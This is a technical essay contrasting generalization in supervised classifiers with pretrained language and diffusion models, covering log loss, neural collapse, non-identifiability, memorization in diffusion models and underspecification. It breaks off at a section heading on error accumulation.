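# Where Intuitions from Supervised Classification Mislead About Generalization in Pretrained Generative Models

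## How classification and generative pretraining differ

In supervised classification, a program learns from labelled examples to assign each input one label from a fixed set. Spam filters and programs that name the breed of a dog in a photograph are classifiers. In generative pretraining, a model learns to predict large quantities of text, images or other data, usually without human labelling, and can then produce new data of the same kind. The large language models behind today's chatbots are all first trained this way.

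Generalization is how a trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Textbooks usually teach it using classifiers, and the intuitions students learn this way work well for classifiers. Some of these intuitions also hold for pretrained generative models, but others are wrong and can mislead anyone trying to forecast what such a model will do after further training or in a new use.

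### A spam filter

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) is a dataset of 4,601 emails. The dataset represents each email as 57 numbers: 48 are frequencies of particular words, six are frequencies of particular characters, and three measure runs of capital letters. Each email also has a label, 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. A classifier trained on the data can output only these two values, which make up the label set.

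To build a filter, an engineer holds back some of the emails as a test set and fits the model to the rest, the training set. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it, machine learning turns on this "one simple trick": builders may do what they like with the training set, and the test set decides who did best. The quantity they all care about is the average risk,

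$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big].$$

Here f is the filter, x an email, y its true label, D the distribution that emails come from, and ℓ the loss, which measures how bad each prediction is. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R is the error rate. The engineer can't compute R without having every email, so they average the loss over the emails they have. The generalization gap is the difference between R and the average loss on the training set.

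The test set can be used to estimate R only if its examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data (the i.i.d. assumption). The repository reports a typical error of about 7%. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a test set of 1,000 emails would estimate an error rate of that size to within roughly 1.6 percentage points.

Spambase also shows how the assumption limits the result. The legitimate mail came from filed work and personal email, so the word "george" and the area code 650 count as evidence that a message is not spam. (One of the dataset's four creators is George Forman.) That evidence is sound for that office's mail but weak at a firm where nobody is named George, and such a firm could learn almost nothing about its own error rate from the 7% figure.

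A spam filter is trained to minimize a single loss, ℓ. If the builder decides that throwing away good mail is intolerable, the filter will let more spam through: 20–25% of it if no good mail may be lost, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The builder expresses this trade-off by changing ℓ, so the training objective stays close to the filter's purpose.

### Predicting the next token

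A generative model has a broader target than a classifier. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a generative model as a family of probability distributions whose parameters are adjusted during training until the model's distribution approximates the one behind the data. The trained model can then generate new samples, with or without conditioning on an input such as a prompt.

For text, the usual method first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text x of T tokens then factorizes exactly into a chain of smaller predictions:

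$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model supplies each factor, and training minimizes the log loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A model that gives the true next token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits on that token. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 15.6 bits. Training loss is the average of this per-token loss over the training text, and test loss is the same average over held-out text. The text itself provides the label at every position, so no annotator is needed.

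In autoregressive generation, the model outputs a distribution over the next token, a program samples one token from it and appends it to the text, and the longer text becomes the next input. The sampling is random by design, and an unfinished sentence seldom has a single right continuation. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (Su, 2025) contrasts this randomness with earlier classification networks, whose outputs often had to match a single fixed right answer.

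Image generators are also pretrained generative models. Many work by denoising, which refines a whole picture over many steps, whereas a language model extends a partial text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers turn into an assistant through further stages, collectively called post-training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard account. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on pairs of a prompt and a desired response, and sums it over only the response's tokens. Reinforcement learning then changes the kind of objective. The model produces responses, some form of feedback scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

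*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, shows how many steps this takes in practice. The base model goes through pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer contexts. Post-training then consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on comparisons between better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the pretraining of Olmo 3, 150 billion for the two middle stages and 45 billion for post-training, or about 0.7% of the total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the post-training share is closer to 0.3%.

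### Five assumptions

Set beside the spam filter, such a model departs from the classifier's world in at least five places.

| What classification assumes | What a pretrained generative model does |
|---|---|
| **Fixed outputs.** Every answer is one label from a short list. | It picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, but the tokens form texts of any length, most of which nobody has written before. |
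| **Test data like the training data.** | It receives whatever users type, including prompts with no close match in its training data. |
| **One objective.** | It undergoes training on prediction, then on imitating chosen responses, then on a reward. |
| **Learning only through weight changes.** | It also adapts to examples and instructions in the prompt, while its weights stay as they were. |
| **Training effects confined to the trained task.** | Further training on one narrow kind of example can change its replies on unrelated subjects. |

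An input is out of distribution if it is absent from the training data or extremely rare in it. In-context learning is adapting to a task from the prompt alone. Narrow fine-tuning is further training on examples from one small domain or of one behaviour.

The left-hand column is an idealization even for classifiers, as the example of the firm without Georges shows. But an engineer can usually tell when a spam filter is receiving email unlike its training data, because the engineer knows what that data contained. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that when models are trained on web crawls, evaluators neither know nor control what was in the training data. It adds that such models no longer solve a single task, since users can prompt them to attempt almost anything.

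### The complaint in "Simulators"

The 2022 essay "Simulators" is a well-known statement of the complaint. Its pseudonymous author, Janus, wrote it while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. The essay uses "GPT" to mean any transformer (the standard neural network design for text) trained on next-token prediction. Janus argued that capability researchers saw GPT through "a lens inherited from supervised learning" and tested it on closed sets of questions and answers, often ones built for supervised models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper showcased the model's ability to continue a list of solved questions, which Janus thought was an oddly narrow way to introduce a system that could write almost anything.

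According to Janus, the supervised-learning view assumes that training optimizes the model to answer questions correctly and that a task ends once the model answers. Neither assumption holds for pretraining. The log loss measures how well predictions fit the text, whether or not the text is true. If a prompt reads like the start of a forum thread, the best prediction may be a confident mistake or a second question.

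Janus used the sentence "The answer is a question" to argue against the idea that tasks end with an answer. If each word is a token, the sentence yields four training pairs. The model first predicts "answer" from "The". That word then joins the context, and the model predicts "is". It predicts "a" and then "question" in the same way.

The word "answer" is therefore the completion in one pair and part of the context in the other three. Contexts and completions are the same kind of object, so one can always add a completion to the context and run the model again, any number of times. Doing this with a spam filter would be useless, because the label "spam" is not an email. Because generative models can be run repeatedly in this way, Janus concluded that researchers who look only at single answers will underestimate a model that can reach a result over many steps.

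The essay was about base models, and post-training has since made the assumption it rejected partly true. Olmo 3's post-training includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. This puts the model under pressure to be correct, at least where checking is possible. The essay's point about open-ended tasks has held up better. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat it as normal for deployed models to act, take in the response from their surroundings and continue from there.

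### Is next-token prediction just classification?

One objection to this distinction is that next-token prediction is itself classification. At every step, the model receives the context as input and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of labels, the vocabulary. It is trained with the same loss that classifiers use. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) states that training by token prediction "constitutes a classification task", with about 50,000 classes for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, finding "some similarity" between the two. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, applies a classifier's decision rule to the vocabulary.

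Next-token prediction is a classification problem, but an unusual one. Wu and Papyan worked with TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens, each of which is a class. The classes are badly unbalanced, averaging 16,000 examples each with a standard deviation of over 32,000. The labels are also ambiguous. More than half the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so no model could get every label right. Developers also normally stop training after a few passes through the data, long before the training error could approach zero.

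Some theory from classification still applies to language models. In neural collapse, which appears late in the training of classifiers, the network's internal representations of all inputs with the same label contract towards a single point. The points for different labels end up equally far apart, so "car" is no closer to "truck" than to "dog". The strict pattern requires few, balanced, unambiguous classes and long training, and language modelling meets none of these conditions. Wu and Papyan nevertheless found, across 230 small language models they trained, that several features of neural collapse strengthened with scale and correlated with better validation performance. The correlation persisted when they fixed the architecture and varied only the random seed.

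Applied directly to language models, however, the same theory predicts that a fully collapsed network would keep no trace of which contexts resemble each other in meaning, because long contexts almost never occur twice and so nearly every one has a single label in the training data. Language models do keep this information. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this discrepancy in toy languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, 800 inputs combined a shade of colour with a variant of a shape, and each had one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue star, but early in training the representations grouped by shared colour and shape. Given enough capacity and time, they later moved towards the equidistant arrangement that the theory predicts. If full-scale models behave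 the same way, their few passes through the data may leave them in the earlier phase, which a theory of the end state describes poorly. This is a guess based on toy languages with one prediction per example.

The classification view supports some claims about loss. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so they cannot be treated as i.i.d. examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) handled this dependence with martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences in which each step may depend on the past. They proved that, with high probability, a model's expected next-token loss is at most its training loss plus a penalty that grows with the model's compressed size and shrinks as the number of training tokens rises. For models as large as LLaMA2-70B, this bound is lower than the loss from random guessing,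 which earlier bounds had not achieved for any model that writes good text.

The bound applies when the training contexts stay fixed and only the next token is redrawn, so it does not cover new contexts, as Lotfi and colleagues state. They argue that it is still informative because many tokens could plausibly follow a given context, and an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with downstream accuracy across GPT-2 models of different sizes. That correlation is reassuring, but it comes from one family of models, in which the larger ones tend to be better on all measures.

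The view also supports claims about calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), there is strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. When the entire response to a multiple-choice question is one letter, calibration on the next token is also calibration on the answer.

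Calibration can extend even to short free-text answers. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. The proposed explanation is based on the pretraining loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions it answers correctly 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its most likely answer would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. This explanation requires that the model can in effect predict, before its first token, which answer it will reach. Calibration broke down when the models reasoned at length before answering.

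It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) says the wider evidence consistently shows that base models are better calibrated than their instruction-tuned counterparts. Lotfi and colleagues likewise got looser guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA, which had become worse at predicting the next token. The classification view therefore best supports claims about base models, which most people never use.

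A language model's test loss is an average over individual tokens, so it is a poor measure of the quality of a whole output. One wrong sign can ruin a page of algebra while barely changing the mean loss. The spam filter's 7%, by contrast, is an error rate for its complete output. A test set also can't sample whole sequences as thoroughly as it samples two labels, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of length 20.

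Prompts never seen in training escape the loss for a reason that a standard identity makes plain. If p is the true distribution of texts and q the model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other term is the KL divergence, which measures how far q is from p, weighted by how often each outcome occurs under p. A prompt that never occurs under p has weight zero, so the model could continue it in any way without changing the loss. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with equal test loss can behave differently on such prompts. A model's behaviour on them depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

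Finally, the formula leaves out aims. A spam filter's loss nearly describes the filter's purpose. The log loss on a detective novel is calculated the same way for the detective's lines as for the murderer's, and a model that has learned to predict both well can continue in either voice, depending on the prompt.

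## Why equal test loss does not mean equal behaviour

The classical question about generalization is whether a model that does well on its training data will also do well on a test set from the same distribution. Large language models mostly do, because their training sets are so big that training loss and test loss end up close together. But two models with the same test loss may still respond differently to the prompts people give them, and we can't predict those differences from the loss.

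### From training loss to test loss

Statistical learning theory traditionally approached the classical question through capacity, which is roughly the variety of functions that a class of models can represent. One measure of it, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best function in a class H can match labels chosen by coin flips. For n training inputs x and random labels σ, each +1 or −1, it is

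$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\Big].$$

If the value is near 0, the class can't fit noise, so a good fit to real labels is evidence of a real pattern. A good fit to the training data guarantees nothing if the value is near 1, because the class can then fit anything.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in effect ran this test on working image classifiers. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network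 also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test set. Networks could also fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Low capacity can't be the reason these networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 restatement of the puzzle, points out that if the networks could in effect represent only simple functions, they would have had a high training error on random labels. Zhang and colleagues found almost no training error.

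Explicit regularization, techniques added to training to discourage overfitting, didn't explain it either. Together, random image cropping and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Most of the networks could still fit random labels with the penalty on, but AlexNet could not.

Many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, but some of them do very badly on the test set. Theorists began to ask why training tends to find a good one. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm favours some solutions over others. In linear models, for example, stochastic gradient descent (adjusting the weights a little after each small batch of examples) finds a solution with small weights.

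Reizinger and colleagues argue that researchers also need to ask a different question about language models. They study the "saturation regime", in which a model has reached the lowest possible test loss, and point out that many different models can share that minimum. The data and the loss are then not enough to distinguish models that behave differently, a problem called non-identifiability. It can arise because some prompts never occur in the training distribution, because some occur too rarely to noticeably affect the loss, or because different weights compute the same function.

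### Prompts that break the pattern

The simplest example uses an artificial language whose only strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". It has a counting rule, that the numbers of a's and b's must match, and an ordering rule, that no a may follow a b. The prompt "abaa" already violates the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in the training distribution and no continuation can make it grammatical. But a continuation can still satisfy the counting rule, since adding "bb" gives three of each letter.

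Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer transformer on strings of this kind up to 256 letters long, then gave it eight-letter prompts that no grammatical string begins with. It completed them with matching counts 43.7% of the time, while an untrained network never did.

They also trained two variants with an extra loss term on completions of ungrammatical prompts. These completions had unequal counts for the adversarial variant and equal counts for the "oracle" variant.

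| Training | Validation loss | Completions with matching counts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses are only approximately equal, and they happen to be in the same order as the success rates, so the experiment is a slightly imperfect illustration of the argument. The argument doesn't depend on the experiment, because prompts with probability zero don't contribute to the loss.

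The spread among the 20 ordinary runs may be more informative. They used the same data and objective with different random seeds, yet the best run followed the counting rule nearly twice as often as the worst. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% average to inductive bias, since the loss doesn't reward following the rule on these prompts, but they don't identify the bias.

### What a rare prompt costs

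Almost no prompt in a real language has a probability of exactly zero. But a very small probability has nearly the same effect, as a short calculation shows. Let s be a prompt, with p and q the true and model distributions as before. The KL divergence between p and q includes, for each s, the term

$$p(s)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Suppose that s has probability 10⁻⁹. One model continues it exactly as p would. A second model agrees with the first on everything else but is 20 nats worse on the continuations of s. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, about 1.44 bits.) Twenty nats is an enormous error. It means that the second model typically gives the right continuations a probability almost 500 million times too low. Yet the difference in expected loss per text is

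$$10^{-9} \times 20 = 2 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{nats}.$$

An ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss this, because a test set of a million texts has about a one in a thousand chance of containing the prompt.

Test loss is an average over a different distribution of text from the one a particular user sends. A prompt that is rare in the test data may be one that a user types every day. For example, a company's internal form letter can be almost absent from the web and still be the only thing one customer ever sends to the model.

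### Losing in-context learning at almost no cost

Reizinger and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to prove a theorem about in-context learning. They started from a model of training text by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2022). In this model, each document has a hidden concept, such as people's nationalities, and a hidden Markov model generates the text by moving at random between unobserved states and emitting a token at each step.

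A prompt consists of n solved examples of one concept, separated by a delimiter token, and then an unsolved one. If the concept is nationality, the solved examples might be "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American". Xie and colleagues had proved that, under certain assumptions, the completion that the training distribution p makes most probable is the right answer once n is large enough. A model that matched p perfectly would therefore learn in context.

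The theorem is that for any tolerance ε > 0, however small, and every sufficiently large n, some distribution qₙ is within ε of p in KL divergence but still prefers a wrong answer after n examples. The proof constructs qₙ in a few steps.

1. Let qₙ equal p everywhere, except for the final answer in texts that have the format of an n-example prompt.
2. In those texts, let a₁ be the probability that p gives to its top answer and a₂ the probability of the runner-up. Replace a₁ by (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and a₂ by (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is tiny. The total is unchanged, but the runner-up now leads, so the most probable answer is wrong.
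3. This edit at most roughly halves the top answer's probability. When such a text comes up, the added loss is at most about log 2, or 0.69 nats.
4. Such texts are very rare, because a delimiter has to turn up at exactly the right place n times. If each appearance has probability at most c, with c below 1, then the chance of the whole format is at most cⁿ.

Putting the last two steps together gives, for small δ,

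$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_n) \lesssim c^{\,n} \log 2.$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as the prompt grows. If c were one half, always getting the answer wrong after 20 examples would add less than 10⁻⁶ nats to the test loss. Adding examples helps p, but it also makes the prompt rarer, so a failure on it adds less to the loss.

The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't establish whether training would ever find one. It also constructs a separate qₙ for each n, so it does not produce a single model that fails at every prompt length. Reizinger and colleagues note that, in practice, even small transformers with suboptimal loss learn in context. Something in training evidently favours in-context learning, and low loss alone doesn't explain it.

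### Same function, different fine-tuning

Two networks with different weights can also produce the same output for every possible input. No test of their outputs could distinguish them, but they may behave differently after further training.

Two models with the same test loss can respond very differently to fine-tuning, even when they compute the same function. Consider a model with two weights, f(x) = abx. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 100, b = 0.01 both compute f(x) = x. A small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 10,000 for the second. Fine-tuning on the same example with the same small learning rate therefore changes the second model's output about 5,000 times as much as the first's.

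For evidence from actual language models, Reizinger and colleagues rely on *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Liu and colleagues used artificial sources of text, so they could calculate the true probability of every token and hence the lowest loss any model could reach. Their models filled in a missing token instead of continuing a text. To measure how useful a trained network was for a new task, they mostly used a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's internal representations.

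One source was a random grammar, and one of the tasks was to name a hidden grammatical category in a sentence. A transformer with 235 million parameters had a pretraining loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9% on this task. Liu and colleagues trained another copy with an added objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. Its loss was almost the same, 3.206, but it scored 83.1%. They also evaluated a hypothetical "lookup table", which represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities for the missing token. The lookup table has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but it scored only 71.2%, because a probe can use nothing except those probabilities.

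Larger models also beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points across three text sources. Accuracy on new tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues suggest that flatness explains the difference. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Because text is unpredictable, a language model's loss stays above zero even at its minimum, so each batch of text keeps changing the weights slightly. Liu and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the set of minima, these small changes move the weights towards flatter minima. In their experiments, flatter minima also went with higher accuracy. On another of the grammar tasks, the deliberately spoiled transformer's accuracy was 5.5 points lower than the normal one's, and its minimum was more than twice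 as sharp.

This evidence is narrower than the claim it supports. Reizinger and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' result as a 10% difference in accuracy after fine-tuning between models with the same loss. Liu and colleagues report a ten-point difference, from 40.4% to 50.5%, but they used linear probes on transformers of different sizes. These models had nearly equal losses but were not identical functions. The two-weight model proves that identical functions can fine-tune differently, but it is less clear how much this matters for large language models.

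### Image generators that must not reach the minimum

In all of these examples, reaching the lowest loss is harmless but insufficient. But a diffusion model, which generates images by denoising, would only reproduce its training images if it reached the lowest possible training loss.

Training takes an image x, adds random noise of strength σ to get a noisy version y, and penalizes the squared difference between x and the network's guess at it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a finite training set x₁, …, x_N, the function with the lowest possible training loss has an exact formula:

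$$f^*(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(y)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The guess at the clean image that minimizes training loss is an average of the training images, weighted towards those nearest to the noisy image y. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe how a generator that follows this formula ends up copying a training image. As the picture drifts towards one training image, that image's weight grows, which pulls the picture closer still. Any original picture must therefore come from a network that has failed to minimize its training loss.

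The Inception network fitted its training labels perfectly and still classified most new photographs correctly, but a diffusion model that fitted its training images perfectly could only reproduce them. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue for this reason that theories built for supervised learning don't transfer. They separate novelty, meaning that the outputs are not copies, from fidelity, meaning that they resemble the true distribution. A generator of pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that copies its training data has high fidelity but no novelty. In principle, a perfect fit would also prevent a language model from producing anything new, because the exact minimizer of log loss on a finite corpus would give probability only to documents in that corpus.

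A diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would only copy its training images, so what a working model does depends on how it falls short of that minimum. An experiment by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, suggests that it falls short in a highly systematic way. They split a collection of face photographs into sets with no image in common, trained one network on each, and had both networks generate an image from the same initial noise. With up to 100 training images apiece, each network produced near-copies of its own training faces. At 1,000 images, the outputs were distorted but still resembled particular training faces. At 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which resembled no image in either training set.

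100,000 images are far too few to determine a distribution over pictures on their own, so inductive bias must have supplied the rest. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks denoise by shrinking an image's components along wave-like patterns that follow its contours. The networks do this even for artificial images where another method would be better, which is good evidence of a built-in preference. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters, but reports that transformers don't appear to share the preference.

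Kamb and Ganguli describe the bias differently, and their description predicts individual pictures. A convolutional network is local, so each pixel's update depends only on a patch around it, and equivariant, so shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. They derived the best possible denoiser under these two constraints. It has the same form as the formula above, except that the weights compare patches instead of whole images. One part of the picture can then move towards a patch from one training image while a distant part moves towards a patch from another. The result is a mosaic that may not appear as a whole in the training set. Equivariance without locality would give only shifted copies of training images.

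Their formula needs no training, apart from fitting how the patch size changes during denoising. They ran it from the same noise as trained convolutional networks and compared the results picture by picture. The median r², the share of variation in the network's output that the formula accounted for, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image datasets. The theory also explains why generated people and animals often have the wrong number of limbs, a familiar defect. Late in denoising, each patch is too small to show how many limbs the rest of the picture already has.

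The median r² on CIFAR10 fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. Attention seems to help assemble the patches into coherent objects, but the theory doesn't yet describe how. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports a local bias common to image diffusion models, which suggests that the local part of the theory applies to more than one kind of network.

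In November 2026, *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* extended the account to diffusion over discrete tokens. If an image is a grid of H × W tokens with K possible values each, locality reduces the number of combinations to match from K^(HW) to K^(w²) for patches of width w. For a black-and-white image 28 pixels on a side and patches of width 5, the number falls from 2⁷⁸⁴ to 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

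Locality can't be the full explanation, though, because these networks do copy training images if they train long enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long that takes. They trained networks of about four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces, and counted an output as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The networks began producing good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Memorization began after roughly 300 steps per training image.

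By that arithmetic, a network trained on 1,000 faces starts copying them at about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 32,768 faces starts at almost ten million. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before the images were good. With more faces than that, the model generates good, new images for a period before it starts copying, and that period lengthens as the dataset grows.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay grew in proportion to the dataset even when they used the entire training set at every step, which rules out the explanation that a network with more images sees each one less often. They attribute the delay to neural networks learning smooth functions first. The exact minimizer is very jagged at low noise, because it has to jump from one training image to the next, whereas a smooth approximation to it is close to the true distribution.

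Marion and Wu confirmed the proportional delay on CIFAR10 with networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. They consider it largely settled that large diffusion models rarely copy their training data because developers stop training long before copying would start. They think the open question is what the models learn before that point. However, Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible portion of their training images.

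Marion and Wu also found that the gap between training and test scores is nearly useless for detecting when a model starts copying its training images. The Fréchet Inception distance, a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set. During training, it was almost the same whether the reference was the training set or the test set, even as the model went from generating new images to copying. This is because the two sets come from the same distribution and have similar statistics, so copies of the training images are also close to the test set. Test loss shows the change, but it is a poor guide to how good the images look.

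Dai and Gifford (2026) studied who deserves credit for a generated image in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They developed a way to remove training examples from a finished diffusion model without retraining it. In models with enough training data, they could often remove any one example, or everything by any one creator, and still get the same output. This is consistent with the result that two networks generated the same face after training on sets of photographs that did not overlap.

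### Classifiers have the problem too

One could object that none of this is specific to generative models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that classifiers with the same test accuracy also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones.

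D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random initialization. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used for the training data than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and it is the same phenomenon as the variation between runs in the a-and-b language.

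The objection is right that equal test loss did not guarantee equal behaviour for classifiers either, but the exceptions matter more often for language models. A hospital usually knows which cameras it owns and can test a classifier on each. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted check, which works because the list of likely changes is short and the correct label stays the same. Users of a language model, however, write new kinds of prompt all the time. Two of the main reasons to use such a model are that it can follow unusual instructions and learn from a list of examples, and it does both on prompts that contribute almost nothing to the test loss.

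Inductive bias also has a different role. In the classical account, it explains why a network with low training error also has low test error. Liu and colleagues point out that language models have little gap between training and test error, so inductive bias matters because it determines which of the models with equally good test loss training produces. The ResNet-50 experiment shows that classifiers need this kind of selection too. The diffusion result departs further from classification, because a diffusion model has to avoid the minimum of its training loss to be useful and a classifier does not.

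Non-identifiability means that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, but trained models with equal loss may still behave alike. The two networks produced nearly the same face, whereas the small transformers ranged from 34% to 63% on the same rule. Researchers can't infer the amount of variation from the loss, so they have to measure it for each behaviour they care about.

### How well loss predicts ability

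Developers still watch pretraining loss closely, with good reason. Liu and colleagues, who questioned the practice in 2022, agreed that loss generally correlates strongly with performance on later tasks. Lotfi and colleagues' results for GPT-2 models are consistent with this.

Such correlations mostly come from comparing models of different sizes, and the exceptions occur among models with roughly the same loss. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a deep, narrow transformer outperformed a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss, and other work in which larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with similar losses. The differences they found in their own experiments, 2 to 7 points, are small compared with the gains from scaling. They used artificial text because nobody can yet show that a model has reached the minimum loss on real text.

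Pretraining loss is a reasonable guide to whether a larger training run is likely to yield a more capable model of the same kind. It is much less useful for choosing between architectures or training methods that reach the same loss, and it is almost no help in predicting how a model will respond to a particular rare prompt. The link between loss and output quality is even weaker for image generators. Marion and Wu note that classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for strengthening the prompt's influence on the picture, makes images look better while lowering the probability that the model assigns to real images.

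## From picking a label to generating a sequence

A spam filter chooses between two outputs, while a language model that writes T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens chooses among V^T. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 500-token answer, which is roughly a page, there are about 10^2,349 possible outputs. That is too many to score one by one, so the model builds an answer token by token.

Taking the most probable label at each step, which is called greedy decoding, doesn't necessarily give the most probable sequence. Suppose a model gives the first token A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, but only one can follow B. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.06, while the sequence that starts with B has probability 0.4.

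The most probable sequence can also be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely outcome of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet almost every run has dozens of tails. Sampling avoids this problem because it produces sequences in proportion to their probability.

A task may also have many acceptable answers, such as several valid proofs of one theorem. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, suggest that a realistic loss for such tasks would be zero for every correct output, not just for one target. A model may assign each correct proof a tiny probability even if their total probability is close to 1.

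Finally, a language model's outputs become its inputs. Each token it chooses changes every later prediction, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one email doesn't change the next email. In pretraining, all the contexts came from the training text, but after a 20-token prompt and 500 tokens of answer, the model has written 96% of the text it is continuing.

### How errors accumulate

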